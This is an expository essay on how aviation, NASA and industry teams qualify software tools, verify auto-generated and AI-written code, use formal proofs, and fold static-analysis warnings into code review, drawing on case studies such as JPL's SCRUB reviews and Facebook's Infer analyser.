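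A new edition of the standard can also require a team to requalify a tool, even if neither the tool nor the engineers' experience with it has changed. The standard before DO-178C put all verification tools in one category. According to the FAA's circular, a team that wants to claim equivalence to DO-178C must requalify an older verification tool if its use now calls for TQL-4.

This gives engineers good reason to rely on one exact version of a tool and a strong incentive not to update it. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC*, describe the resulting conflict for a research tool, the model checker ESBMC. It translates a program into logical formulas and searches for a run, up to a set length, that breaks a stated property. It has been in development since 2009, can analyse programs in nine languages and has won 43 awards in verification and testing competitions.

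Those awards don't let an aviation team skip a check. Before a team could do so, Dantas and colleagues explain, someone would have to write operational requirements that state what ESBMC covers, plan and carry out its verification, set up a process for reporting and resolving its faults, and make sure that developers use only the qualified version. Each release that changes the tool's capabilities might then need requalification, and the researchers want to keep adding capabilities.

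They propose freezing one version and qualifying it while research continues on another. They cite two precedents, AbsInt's static analyser ASTRÉE and AdaCore's compiler GNAT Pro. They also think a company may have to maintain the frozen version, since aircraft stay in service for decades. Cordeiro leads ESBMC's development and co-founded a company that is commercialising it, so he has an interest in this proposal, but the precedents suggest it is practical.

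Engineers who followed this plan would get credit for using the older version but not the newer one, even if the newer one found more bugs. This can be sensible, because the team has studied the older version's faults and doesn't yet know the newer version's. The team could also run the latest version as an extra check, but that would be additional work for no credit.

Qualification is feasible for some research tools. NASA funded simulated qualifications of the model checker Java PathFinder and the static analysis engine CodeHawk, and published the results to help applicants and regulators.

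### Could anyone qualify a language model?

Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, calls DO-330 qualification "currently not feasible" for large language models. Charrier (2026), in *AI-Based Tooling*, explains that qualification assumes predictable behaviour, but an AI tool's output is probabilistic. He also asks how the developers trained the AI, whether anyone can estimate how often it will raise false alarms or miss real faults, and whether anyone can explain its decisions. He concludes that a human must stay involved until the qualification standard changes.

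Dantas and colleagues divide the point about unpredictability into several problems. A model may give different answers to the same prompt. Engineers can reduce this variation by turning off random sampling and fixing the random seed, though differences in computing infrastructure may still cause some. A model may also change when its supplier updates it, so a team can keep to one version, as it would with any qualified tool. The hardest problem is that rewording a prompt can change the answer even when the meaning stays the same.

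A repeatable model could still give the same wrong answer every time. Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem because it weakens the evidence from testing. If a conventional checker finds one missing initialisation, engineers can read its rules and see why it should find similar ones. A language model that handles one test log correctly may fail on another that looks equivalent to an engineer, so its successes on a sample are weaker evidence that it will handle other logs correctly.

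The argument against qualifying a language model is very strong at TQL-1, because of the missing translation rules. Qualifying one at TQL-4 looks almost as difficult, since someone would have to describe every function of a system that will attempt nearly any task it is given in words. DO-330 lets a team qualify some functions of a tool separately if a protection mechanism stops the others from interfering. But a language model uses largely the same network for all its tasks, so it is hard to see where such a mechanism could go.

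The case is weaker at TQL-5, where a team doesn't need to know how the supplier developed the tool. Charrier's questions about training and explanation are therefore not formal obstacles. A team can at least partly answer his question about error rates by measuring them for a fixed model, prompt and task.

The measurement would require a large sample. Suppose the AI that judges test logs catches every failure in a random sample of *n* failed runs. The team can then be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than about 3/*n* of such failures. To show a miss rate below one in 1,000, the team would need roughly 3,000 failed runs without a single miss. Future logs would also have to resemble the sample, and the team might have to repeat the measurement after changing the model or prompt.

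It is uncertain whether a certification authority would accept this. TQL-5 requires evidence that a tool meets its operational requirements, and a low error rate may not provide that. But the committee originally aimed to match the manual process, and a team could in principle measure how often its own engineers misread test logs. Neither Seres nor Charrier mentions a team that tried this and failed. Their conclusion is well founded for unchecked code generation but is more of a prediction for a narrow checking task.

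### Checking every output

People usually reply that a language model doesn't need to be qualified, because engineers can check whatever it produces. This is a correct reading of the rules, and Seres recommends this approach. He wants projects to label everything that AI generates and record whether someone has reviewed it, since an unlabelled draft could be mistaken for one that a colleague has already checked. His company, Astra Labs, offers AI software for this kind of work, so the recommendation suits its business.

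The automotive supplier AUMOVIO has tried something similar on production code. *Generation and Verification* (2026) describes a coding assistant with separate functions for generating and verifying code. In a pilot, developers used the verification function more than any other, and ran it on their own existing code as well as on AI output. They preferred the faster of the configurations they tried. They did not fully trust the assistant's output despite its good scores, and wanted to check code themselves and to know where they could depend on the automated verdict. The rules assume this attitude, but a small pilot can't show whether it would last through months of mostly correct output.

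The reply also assumes that the checks can find the AI's mistakes. In an example from Seres, an engineer asks a language model to write a unit test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The model's test calls the function twice, treats the second result as the "expected" answer and compares the two. For a function like this, the test passes whatever the function does. It would still count towards code coverage, so a team that looked only at the coverage figures would think the function was well tested.

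Engineers can catch a test like that by reading it, but reading everything takes much of the time that the AI saved. A team can automate the checking instead, but then it has to decide whether the checker needs to be qualified. DO-330 has guidance on using a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. The team has to consider whether the checker covers every objective that applies to the output, whether engineers have set it up correctly, whether one mistake could affect both tools and whether the unqualified tool could interfere with the checker.

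Checking an AI's code with a qualified tool could take much less qualification work than qualifying the AI. If its code went into Level A software unchecked, the AI would need qualification at TQL-1. A checker can miss errors but can't introduce them, so it would need only TQL-4 or TQL-5, and the AI would need no qualification. In *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*, Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues showed that this approach is feasible for a conventional tool, using a qualified checker to confirm a model checker's proofs.

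*Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) tests this division of labour on AI-written code. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote Java controllers for a ground robot, a safety governor and a chemical detector, and a system called FORGE checked each draft with three formal verification tools. None of the 30 first drafts passed all three. In 15 runs, the model revised its code using the verifiers' results, and every run produced code that passed all three within three rounds. In another 15 runs, the model saw only compiler errors and the results of other preliminary checks, and every final program failed at least one verifier.

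The experiment gives good reason to check the AI's code with other tools, but it doesn't show that engineers can stop checking it themselves. FORGE's verifiers check a translation of the Java, first into a model and then into three formal languages, and nobody has yet proved that the translation preserves the program's meaning. An early version sometimes gave the verifiers trivially true statements, which passed without proving anything useful, so the researchers added a separate check for them. FORGE also traces each requirement to some code, which can reveal that a function is missing but not that it is wrong.

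No one has qualified this tool chain under DO-330, so the researchers describe its output as evidence that "a human assurance engineer can review and trace" and say people should not trust it without examining it.

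## What happens when rules require human understanding of code that a machine wrote?

A military aircraft company designed its flight software around auto-generated code, then could not fit that code into its own quality procedures. *Trusting Computers Through Trusting Humans* (Adam and Spedding, 2007) describes the case, as does Adam's later book chapter of the same title. One of the researchers studied the company's quality assurance while working on it, a method called action research.

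The developers had sensible reasons for using a tool to turn a high-level design into code. It was cheaper and faster than programmers and avoided their slips, although nobody had proved the code correct. To verify the code, they turned to the usual quality procedures and the military standards they had to follow. These required inspections and walkthroughs, in which a programmer leads colleagues through the code. Adam found that, despite their formal wording, the procedures depended on human verification at every step, so someone had to understand the code before anyone could vouch for it.

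The developers never resolved the conflict. In Adam's account, the company was left with two sets of procedures it could not reconcile, one relying on trust in people and the other on trust in computers. She does not call this a failure in the traditional sense.

NASA teams inspect auto-generated code, so Adam's claim that walkthroughs and inspections are "impossible to achieve" with such code is too strong as a general rule. But a walkthrough loses much of its value when no person wrote the code. If colleagues ask a programmer why she tests the pressure before the valve position, her answer may reveal that she misunderstood the requirement. Nobody can ask a code generator that question, and the engineer who drew the model may never have read the code.

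This is a participant's account of one company. It shows that engineers can trust a tool enough to design a system around it and still be unable to get its output accepted under the rules. We can't tell from it whether the generator was any good.

### What NASA wants under control

NASA's requirement for auto-generated code, SWE-146, obliges the project manager to define an approach to seven things:

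- verifying and validating the generator
- configuration management of the generator and its data, which means recording versions and controlling who may change them
- the limits and allowable scope of generated code
- verifying and validating the generated code by the same standards and processes as handwritten code
- comparing actual use of generated code with the plan
- manual changes to generated code
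- configuration management of the generator's input, its output and any modifications to that output

In August 2019, NASA released version C of its software directive, which added the requirement that generated code be verified to the same standards and processes as handwritten code. Version B required projects to plan how they would verify generated code, but it did not require the methods to match those for handwritten code.

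Version C also introduced *SWE-206*, which requires developers and suppliers to give NASA electronic access to the models, simulations and data from which they generated software. Without them, NASA could read a supplier's code but would have trouble changing it, because the sensible way to fix generated code is to fix the model and run the generator again. Software assurance staff must confirm that NASA's engineers and the IV&V group have this access. According to its change log, the NASA handbook has also included a topic on auto-generated code for these staff, numbered 8.11, since January 2020.

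An older edition of the NASA handbook, written for version B, gives the fullest reasons for SWE-146. It tells projects to check every version of the generator they use, including updates during development. It suggests setting the scope of generated code based on cost, the code's safety criticality and complexity, and how easily engineers can separate it from handwritten code. It also says projects must fully test the output, because most code generators are unqualified and nothing guarantees that they translate correctly.

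The same guidance treats the model as more important than the code, calling fully generated code "a disposable good". Engineers normally leave such code alone, since the next run of the generator would overwrite their edits. If they have to change it by hand, perhaps to connect it to older software, they need a procedure for tracking each edit and carrying it into the next version.

The guidance notes that projects typically leave fully generated source code out of configuration management because they can always reproduce it. This practice is in tension with SWE-146, which calls for an approach to managing the output as well as the input. The two are compatible only if the team can actually reproduce the code, which requires the same model, generator version, settings and scripts. A lesson in NASA's database from the International Space Station warns that the Matrix X code generator could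 cause serious problems if teams did not control the versions of both the tool and the code it generated, or if they skipped unit-level verification. Editing the code by hand could make these problems worse.

### Do people review the model or the code?

NASA projects choose which code to peer review, but NASA's peer review requirement, read together with SWE-146, means that a project shouldn't exempt code merely because a machine wrote it. NASA (2013) also added guidance to its inspection standard on adapting inspections to auto-generated code.

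For the first test flight of the Orion crew capsule, the guidance, navigation and control team chose Simulink, a graphical modelling tool, and its maker's code generators, according to Jackson and Henry's *Orion GN&C Model Based Development*. By the critical design review, the team had generated more than 60,000 lines of code. Tech Briefs reports that a review of the models and related material, which had already been shown to work, replaced a detailed requirements review. The team still checked the code, and a NASA presentation on Orion lists an inspection process and unit tests for both the models and the generated code.

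Engineers can reasonably review a working model instead of a written requirement, because they can run the model and see what it does. But they can't tell from the model how the generator will translate it, so someone still has to examine the code.

Understanding machine-written code is hard work. Denney and Fischer write in *A Verification-Driven Approach to Traceability and Documentation for Auto-Generated Mathematical Software* that reviewers of mathematical flight code have to trace textbook formulas into the generated program. Reviewers also have to check things that may not be explicit in either the model or the code, such as physical units and coordinate frames. A reviewer can understand every line of a program that adds two velocities and still not notice that the designer measured them in different frames.

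Requiring someone to read code does not ensure that they will reject bad code. Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software*, cite research in which people often chose to use automatically generated code that was incorrect.

One response is to make the reviewers' job easier. Denney and Fischer, in *Generating Code Review Documentation for Auto-Generated Mission-Critical Software*, present AutoCert, a plug-in that works with different code generators. It tries to prove that generated code meets a set of safety requirements, then writes a report in ordinary language for the code reviewers. They still have to understand why the code is safe, but they no longer have to reconstruct the whole argument from the code.

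The same researchers argue in *Extending Source Code Generators for Evidence-based Software Certification* that verifying a realistic generator to the same standard as its code is infeasible. They propose producing evidence for each output instead. If a small, carefully designed core of software checks that evidence, nobody has to trust the generator. (A qualified code generator is the exception, but few suppliers pay for one.)

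### Checking one translation at a time

NASA writes runtime monitors in a language called Copilot, which is unrelated to GitHub's AI assistant. These monitors are small programs that watch a vehicle while it operates and raise an alarm when something breaks a stated rule. An engineer describes the monitor in Copilot, and a compiler turns the description into C code. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes CopilotVerifier, a program that runs alongside the compiler and tries to prove that each piece of generated C behaves as the Copilot description requires.

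Scott and colleagues had an industrial budget, so they used translation validation, which checks what the compiler produced on a particular run, regardless of how it was produced. They finished the project in just under a year, and the verifier has fewer than 2,000 lines of its own code. They could instead have tried to prove the compiler itself correct, but such proofs can be long. CompCert, a verified C compiler that Airbus uses for aircraft control systems, needed about 100,000 lines of proof for 42,000 lines of compiler code, according to Brun and colleagues.

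The running example is a thermostat. At each tick it averages the last five temperatures, then turns the heat on if the average is below 18°C and off if it is above 21°C. In Copilot, the temperatures form an endless stream. The C code can't store all of it, so it keeps five values in an array, with an index that marks the oldest. Each new temperature overwrites the oldest one, and the index moves forward one slot, returning to the start after the last.

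To show that these two versions behave alike, CopilotVerifier uses a bisimulation. This is a way of pairing the states of two systems so that whenever one takes a step, the other can take a step with the same visible effect, and both arrive in paired states again. If the systems also start in paired states, an outside observer can never tell them apart. For a stream *s* at time *n* and an array *buf* with *k* slots and index *idx*, the states are paired when

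*s*(*n* + *i*) = *buf*[(*idx* + *i*) mod *k*], for every *i* from 0 to *k* − 1.

In words, reading the array from its index onwards gives the next *k* values of the stream.

The verifier first checks the starting states. The thermostat's stream and array each begin with five values of 19.5, so there are five equalities to prove. To cover an arbitrary later moment, the verifier fills the stream and the array with matching symbols instead of numbers, advances both versions by one tick and checks that they still match. Since the symbols could stand for any temperatures, this one check covers every tick.

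Suppose the first new temperature is 38.2°C. The C code overwrites slot 0 with it and moves the index to slot 1. Reading from slot 1 gives four values of 19.5 followed by 38.2, which matches the stream from time 1. The average is now 23.2°C, so both versions turn off the heat at the next tick.

For that general step, the verifier must prove 44 statements. Ten are about matching values, 30 about whether the C code stays within the array, and four about whether both versions send the same heating commands at the same times. The verifier passes each statement to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that would make the statement false and can often prove that none exist.

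The developers tried the verifier on examples from Copilot's test suite and found bugs in Copilot, all of which its maintainers have since fixed. Scott and colleagues cite eight bug reports: two on unsafe use of memory, four on incorrect C code and two on operations that behaved differently in Copilot and C. In one of these last two, the generated C returned 1 as the sign of zero, which Copilot defines as 0. A monitor that used the sign of a valve's speed to tell its direction would have reported a stationary valve as opening.

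A human reviewer could easily miss that bug, because the C code is wrong for only one input and the reviewer would have to compare the code with a definition written elsewhere to see the error. Solvers are better than people at this kind of tedious comparison.

### What Copilot's users still have to trust

CopilotVerifier proves that a mathematical model of the Copilot program matches a mathematical model of the C program, so people have to trust that both models are right. To model the C program, the verifier translates the code into an intermediate form with Clang, an ordinary compiler, then simulates that form with a library called Crucible. A bug in Clang or Crucible could make a proof worthless. The developers say they have no robust way to test the Copilot model beyond careful engineering and comparing it by hand with Copilot's interpreter.

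The code that flies may also differ from the code that was verified. CopilotVerifier always runs Clang with optimisation turned off, because an optimising compiler can rearrange memory in ways the verifier can't follow, for example by replacing an array of length one with a simple variable. Engineers who later optimise the code for the vehicle are trusting Clang to preserve its meaning.

Floating-point arithmetic leaves a larger gap. By default, the verifier checks that the C code applies the same floating-point operations as the Copilot program in the same order, but does not examine the results. Scott and colleagues used this approach on a monitor that warns when a drone is too close to another aircraft, and the main proof took less than a second. The proof does not show that the arithmetic is accurate enough to give a warning in time.

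Users can add their own assumptions. If a monitor adds 1 to a 32-bit sensor value, the verifier will normally reject it, because adding 1 to the largest possible value would cause an overflow. The engineer can declare that the sensor never produces that value, and the verifier will accept this without checking it. Someone then has to make sure that the rest of the software satisfies that assumption. The verifier also assumes that the functions responding to an alarm, which other programmers write, won't corrupt the monitor's memory.

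NASA's Langley Research Center flew verified monitors on drones to warn of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. To support its case for flight, the team used randomised tests for crashes in addition to the proof, and used tests and measurements to show that the monitors' use of time and memory was bounded. The team's reliance on the proof looks well calibrated, because it used the proof for the translation and other evidence for what the proof didn't cover.

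Auditors are in a different position because they did not build the verifier. Scott and colleagues have added a setting that prints every statement the verifier proves, with a plain-language description and the formula behind it. They also sketch how to arrange these statements in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They say that making the evidence acceptable to auditors remains unfinished.

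People can also miss errors when they read such evidence. The report's explanation of how the verifier treats the sum *x* + 42 says that *x* must be less than 2³¹ − 32 to avoid overflowing a signed 32-bit integer. The limit should be 2³¹ − 42, and ten values that satisfy the printed condition would overflow. Nothing suggests that the tool makes this mistake, but several authors who know the subject well missed it. An auditor checking hundreds of such conditions by eye would probably miss some errors too.

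### When an AI writes the proof

The effort required is a common reason not to prove software correct. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Brun and colleagues argue that language models could reduce that effort by writing proofs as well as code.

Engineers could accept such a proof without trusting the model. A proof checker tests each step mechanically and rejects a false one whether a person or an AI wrote it. An aviation team could then try to qualify the checker instead of the language model.

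Even if proofs became easy to produce, engineers would still have to check what each one establishes. The seL4 team proved that the kernel's C code meets a detailed specification. Other proofs may cover much less. For example, an AI might prove only that a message-decoding library cannot crash with a memory error on messages of up to 1,000 bytes, provided that only one thread uses it.

An engineer who wanted to use that library in a spacecraft would have to read the claim carefully. If her program called the library from several threads at once, the proof wouldn't apply. The proof also wouldn't rule out faults that appear only on longer messages, so she would need to know how long her messages can get. Even if the library never crashed, it could still return the wrong answer.

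She would also depend on the proof checker and its model of the programming language. Both are better to depend on than a language model, because many people can use and scrutinise the same checker, and a bug found once can be fixed for everybody. But an error in either could affect every proof that relies on it, whereas mistakes by separate human reviewers would be more scattered.

The specification is the hardest part to delegate. Brun and colleagues point out that a proof shows only that code meets its specification, so it has limited value if the specification is wrong or incomplete. Full formal specifications often take more code than the program itself and can be almost as difficult to validate. Memory safety largely avoids this difficulty because almost everyone wants it from almost every program, which makes it a good target for proofs about many libraries at once.

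The propellant valve function has no such shortcut. To formalise "Close the valve within half a second when tank pressure climbs too high", an engineer must decide what pressure is too high, whether the half second starts when the pressure crosses the limit or when the sensor reports it, and what the software should do if two sensors disagree. If she gets the limit wrong, a proof will confirm that the code uses the wrong limit. The proof could then do harm if the team relies on it and drops a test on real hardware that would have exposed the error.

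Brun and colleagues hope that AI will also question users about what they want and turn the answers into a formal specification. That could produce better specifications than busy engineers write alone. It would also recreate the aircraft company's problem, because someone would have to understand and vouch for a specification that a machine wrote. A specification that people can read and try out on examples should be easier to vouch for than thousands of lines of generated code, but only if it stays much shorter than the code.

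### What a regulator will accept

In aviation, DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows a team to use formal proof instead of some of the reviews, analyses and tests otherwise required. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, and the method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. The team must also state and justify every assumption.

A proof about source code doesn't automatically apply to the compiled program that runs on the aircraft. To use the proof in place of tests of that program, the team must also show that compilation preserved the proven property. Some tests on the target computer are still required, because a proof can't show whether the hardware behaves differently from its model.

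Proof also changes what coverage means, because a proof can deal with every input at once. Under DO-333, the team must therefore show that the proofs fully cover each requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code has no unintended data flows or parts that no requirement calls for. These checks are partly meant to address the specification gap, but completeness is still a judgement, because a team can't prove that it has thought of every requirement.

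Under these rules, a Copilot proof would count for less than its success message suggests. When it succeeds, CopilotVerifier reports that the C program's behaviour "precisely matches" the Copilot specification. A team claiming credit for tests on the flight computer would still have to address the optimising compiler and the unexamined floating-point arithmetic. To rely on the verifier's result without checking it, the team would also have to qualify the verifier. Scott and colleagues say there are few examples of successful formal methods in safety-critical practice, so the team would have little precedent to follow.

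A regulator may also require more than compliance with the supplement. Britain's military rules, as quoted in an amendment proposed by the Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2015), accepted DO-178C and its supplements for safety-related airborne software only with a documented, auditable safety case and a structured safety assessment.

In *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), a history of attempts to prove things about computers and with them, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that groups with different training had different standards for what counted as a proof, and that a proof could persuade only people who agreed on the standard. These findings challenge the argument some advocates of formal methods would make, that a proof removes the need for trust because it is either valid or not.

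His best-known example is VIPER, a microprocessor that a British defence laboratory designed in the 1980s for safety-critical uses. Its promoters advertised the design as mathematically proved. Specialists who examined the work disagreed, because the proof covered only some levels of the design. A company that had bought rights to the technology sued the Ministry of Defence, saying the claim of proof had misled it. The company went into liquidation before the case reached court, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof.

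Adam and Spedding's claim that mathematicians struggle to accept computer-generated proofs is dated, because mathematicians have since become more comfortable with machines. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Referees spent years on the proof but could not certify it completely, partly because it relied on so much computation. In 2014, Hales and his collaborators finished a version that proof checkers could verify in full, which settled the doubts that remained after the referees' reading.

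However, the Kepler conjecture can be stated in a sentence, and mathematicians already agreed on what it meant. The VIPER dispute was about what the promoters had proved, so a better proof checker would not have ended it. Flight software is closer to the VIPER case. A checker can settle whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, so engineers need much less trust in whoever wrote the proof. They still have to agree that the specification describes the right behaviour, that the assumptions hold on the vehicle and that this kind of evidence may replace a test or a walkthrough. DO-333 records part of such an agreement for civil aviation. The aircraft company's developers worked under standards that recognised only human inspection, so even a flawless proof might not have got their code approved.

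## Do engineers act on automated checks more when the checks are part of code review?

An organisation can build automated checks into human inspection. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) did this when it wrote the flight software for the Curiosity rover, which landed on Mars in 2012. Four static analysers ran over all the code every night. When a module came up for review, a tool called SCRUB displayed the analysers' latest warnings, and colleagues added their own comments beside them. The engineer who owned the module had to respond to every warning and comment.

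The author of the valve function trusted her analyser to find overflows but didn't run it, because a clean report earned her team no credit. Under JPL's process, the analysers would already have run, and she would have had to answer their warnings. She would have acted on the tool's output without any change in her opinion of it or in the credit for using it.

### Forty thousand answers

*Support for Systematic Code Reviews with the SCRUB Tool* (Holzmann, 2010) describes a three-phase review process. In the first phase, the analysers run and expert reviewers enter their comments over about a week. The developer then has about a week to respond. On Curiosity, the possible answers were "agree", which committed the owner to changing the code, "disagree", and "discuss", for items that needed clarifying. A single meeting at the end settled the remaining disputes.

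JPL held 145 of these reviews between 2008 and 2012, covering about 10,000 comments from colleagues and 30,000 reports from tools. About 84 percent of all items led to a change in the code, and the rates for comments and tool reports differed by less than 2 percent. Owners disagreed with 12.3 percent of items, but they were overruled at the final meeting on a third of those and had to make a fix. They asked to discuss another 6.4 percent, and about 60 percent of those led to a change.

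An average review therefore had about 69 comments and 207 tool reports. The owner disputed or queried about 52 of these, and a two-hour meeting would allow a little over two minutes for each. The process worked only because owners accepted the other 80 percent or so in writing. JPL used the time it saved to review critical modules more than once.

The 84 percent is good evidence that engineers acted on the tools' output, but weaker evidence that the warnings were right, because JPL's coding standard required all code to pass the compiler and a good static analyser without warnings. A code owner who thought a warning was harmless still had a reason to rewrite the line until the warning disappeared. The team also picked analysers with fairly low false-alarm rates and chose coding rules that tools could check.

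The figures are also slightly inconsistent. If every "agree" had led to a change, the total would have been about 89 percent. Perhaps some owners agreed but didn't change the code, or perhaps JPL counted the categories differently.

JPL's figures also can't isolate the effect of review. Holzmann told Communications of the ACM that SCRUB made each night's results available to all developers immediately, so some may have fixed warnings before any review began. JPL didn't publish a fix rate for the same analysers used without reviews.

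JPL kept the approach, and Barner (2018), in *CAE-SCRUB for Incorporating Static Analysis into Peer Reviews*, describes a later version that treated each analyser as a "peer". Reviewers voted on the warnings, the lead developer filtered out false alarms, and the meeting covered only the items reviewers disagreed on. Barner also notes that the number of warnings could be overwhelming, that the tool didn't rank them by severity, and that the quality of the results depended heavily on the analysers' configuration.

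*SWE-135*, the static analysis page in NASA's agency-wide handbook, advises teams to include analyser results in their peer review packages. The requirement itself is only that projects use the tools, so a team could comply without requiring anyone to respond to each warning.

### One analyser in two places

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) provides the comparison that JPL's figures lack, though Facebook's software was not safety-critical. It describes two ways the company used Infer, an analyser for its mobile apps and some of its server code. At first, Infer ran every night on the whole Android codebase. The Infer team looked through the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the programmers who seemed best able to fix them, but the programmers fixed almost none.

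The team then set Infer to run whenever a programmer submitted a change for review and to post its findings as comments on that change. The fix rate rose to over 70 percent. Facebook had earlier reported a rate of around 80 percent for such comments. The analysis was the same as before, and the team believed that fewer than 20 percent of its warnings were false in either case.

Facebook's programmers gave two reasons for acting more often on bugs reported during code review than on bugs from a nightly list. First, a bug from the list interrupted their current work, and they had to recall how other code worked before they could fix it, whereas during a review they were already thinking about the code. Second, the person who made a change is usually the right person to fix a bug it introduces, whereas the person who introduced an old bug may have left the company.

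A batch of 20 to 30 issues is small, but the difference between almost none and 70 percent is far too large to be luck. However, the two setups also differed in what they reported. In review, Infer by default reported only new problems, while the nightly run covered the whole codebase, including old bugs. *Tracking the Evolution of Static Code Warnings* (2022) reports that developers show less interest in thousands of old warnings. That may be sensible if the code has run for years without trouble. Facebook might have raised the fix rate a lot just by promptly sending each programmer a list of their own new bugs.

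Another Facebook analyser, Zoncolan, shows that lists can work. It looks for security and privacy flaws in the company's web code, and security engineers go through its list of warnings for the whole codebase as part of their job. Over six months, Zoncolan caught 211 severe issues in changes under review and another 122 through the list. People seem to act on a list if reading it is their responsibility. NASA's IV&V process similarly requires the project manager to answer every issue.

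### What engineers learn from false alarms

A high fix rate shows that engineers rely on the checks, but whether they are right to do so depends on how many of the warnings were real. *How to Find Actionable Static Analysis Warnings* (2022) explains that researchers use "false alarm" to mean either a warning about something that could never happen when the program runs or any warning that developers choose not to act on. By the second definition, Infer's false alarm rate fell from nearly 100 percent to under 30 percent when Facebook moved it into code review, although Infer had not become more accurate.

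Engineers who have to answer each warning can learn, over many reviews, which of an analyser's warnings to trust, provided they find out whether their answers were right. At JPL, a code owner who wrongly dismissed a warning might hear why from colleagues at the closing meeting. If the meeting upheld the dismissal, the owner had grounds to doubt similar warnings.

When Facebook's security engineers find a false alarm, they explain it to the developers of the Zoncolan analyser, who refine the analysis. A new category of warning goes first to the security engineers and is added to code review only after extensive testing. By 2019, about a third of the categories had been added. In code review, programmers therefore saw mainly the warnings that had proved most reliable, which gave them good reason to take later ones seriously.

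When engineers have to answer every warning, they may fall into routinely giving whichever answer takes the least effort. At JPL, a code owner who disagreed with a warning had to defend the code in a meeting, so for a small fix it was easier to agree. This discourages careless dismissal, but it also encourages owners to rewrite correct code, which can introduce bugs. Letting engineers dismiss a warning with one click makes careless dismissal more likely. With 207 tool reports in a review, some owners would probably start dismissing them without reading them, especially if the first few dozen were false.

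Safety-critical teams may see more false alarms than Facebook did. NASA recommends "sound" analysers for such code, and a sound analyser has to warn about any bug it cannot rule out. Facebook's teams could suppress doubtful warnings and accept that they would miss some bugs. A flight software team that won't accept missed bugs is unlikely to reach a 70 percent fix rate, even if its engineers are careful.

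Filtering is a common remedy. Some researchers train a program on past warnings so that it shows developers only those they are likely to act on. This saves time if the developers' past decisions were good. But if they habitually ignored a type of warning that sometimes pointed to a real problem, the filter would learn to hide those warnings, and nobody would have the chance to notice the mistake.

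*CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an AI agent that sorts warnings into real and false, then writes repairs. It produced plausible fixes for 96.8 percent of 1,000 warnings, meaning that the project still compiled, the warning disappeared without causing new ones, and the existing tests passed. When the researchers removed the static analysis and test checks, the rate dropped to 86.1 percent and the agent produced 123 incorrect fixes. An agent like this could save engineers much tedious work. But if it also filled in the answers in a review like JPL's, a complete set of answers would no longer show that any engineer had thought about the warnings.

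### A check that nobody had to run

The car supplier AUMOVIO let its developers decide whether to run the checker in its coding assistant, which has separate functions for generating, editing and verifying code. In *Generation and Verification* (2026), researchers from AUMOVIO and Amazon Web Services argue that developers should be able to run the checker themselves, because the model that wrote the code is badly placed to judge whether it needs checking. The decision to check therefore doesn't depend on the AI, but a busy developer can still skip the check.

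Nine volunteers used the assistant on their own production work for two weeks and then answered a survey. When asked which function they used most, they selected the verifier four times and generating and editing three times each (they could pick more than one), so the verifier led by only one selection. Developers also chose to run the verifier on their own code, which is more telling because it suggests that they found the check useful in its own right.

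The pilot in *Generation and Verification* relies entirely on the developers' own accounts, with no usage logs and no record of how much generated code they kept. It therefore can't show how often they used the assistant or whether they acted on what it found. Four of the nine developers said they used it daily and four said rarely, so an average would describe few of them.

The developers did not fully trust the assistant's output. When asked how often it followed the rules, one of the nine said "always", five said "most of the time", two said "sometimes" and one said "never". Yet in a separate test on 822 functions, generated C code broke fewer rules than code that AUMOVIO's engineers had already shipped. The engineers' C functions averaged 2.45 violations of the coding rules and 2.20 of the architecture rules, while the best model's averaged 1.22 and 0.54.

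The researchers don't think the generated code was safer. Their scoring programs searched for patterns in the text, such as a check that a pointer is valid before the code uses it. Models add these checks everywhere. An experienced engineer may leave one out because the calling function has already made it, and the scoring program counts the omission as a violation. Extra checks also use memory and complicate timing analysis, which matters in a car's small computers. In C++, where the rules were more about the company's own conventions, the engineers' code had the fewest coding violations.

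The researchers did not test whether the generated functions compiled or met their requirements, so the scores gave developers little reason to trust the code for important work. The developers' caution seems appropriate, whether or not they knew how the scoring worked.

### How much code can people review?

The benefit of putting checks into review depends on reviewers having enough time. In *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development*, Nichols (2020) analysed work logs from 35 industrial projects, five of them in avionics. In the avionics projects, colleagues inspected about 214 lines per hour of effort and removed 68 percent of the defects present, while developers reviewing their own code covered about 709 lines per hour and removed 14 percent.

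Even that 14 percent seems to have come from a static analyser, which the developers usually ran around the time of their personal review. When Nichols removed the analyser's findings from the model, the yield of the review fell to zero. The developers may have hurried because they expected the analyser to find the problems, or they may have been poor at spotting their own mistakes, and the logs don't show which.

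Suppose a team writes 4,000 lines of code a week, with 10 defects per 1,000 lines, and has 20 hours a week for inspection. At about 200 lines an hour, colleagues can inspect everything. They find 68 percent of the 40 defects, or about 27, and leave 13 for the tests to catch. If a code generator triples the volume to 12,000 lines at the same defect rate, the team can spend another 40 hours a week on inspection, inspect a third of the code at the original pace, or read all of it three times as fast.

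| Weekly code and response | Lines read per hour | Hours | Defects found | Defects left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 lines, all inspected | 200 | 20 | 27 | 13 |
| 12,000 lines, all inspected | 200 | 60 | 82 | 38 |
| 12,000 lines, one-third inspected | 200 | 20 | 27 | 93 |
| 12,000 lines, all skimmed | 600 | 20 | 17 | 103 |

The last row uses the 14 percent from the personal reviews. That may be too pessimistic, because colleagues often see what an author misses. Skimming everything would have to catch more than about 23 percent of the defects to beat inspecting a third. The team would also do better to inspect the most dangerous third than a random third.

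Better tools could make up the difference, but if the team still had only 20 hours and inspected a third of the code, the generator and analysers would together have to cut defect density by about 86 percent to leave the original 13 defects. Defects that inspection misses also take longer to fix. In the avionics projects, developers needed about eight minutes to fix a defect found in a colleague's inspection and nearly four hours to fix one found in system testing.

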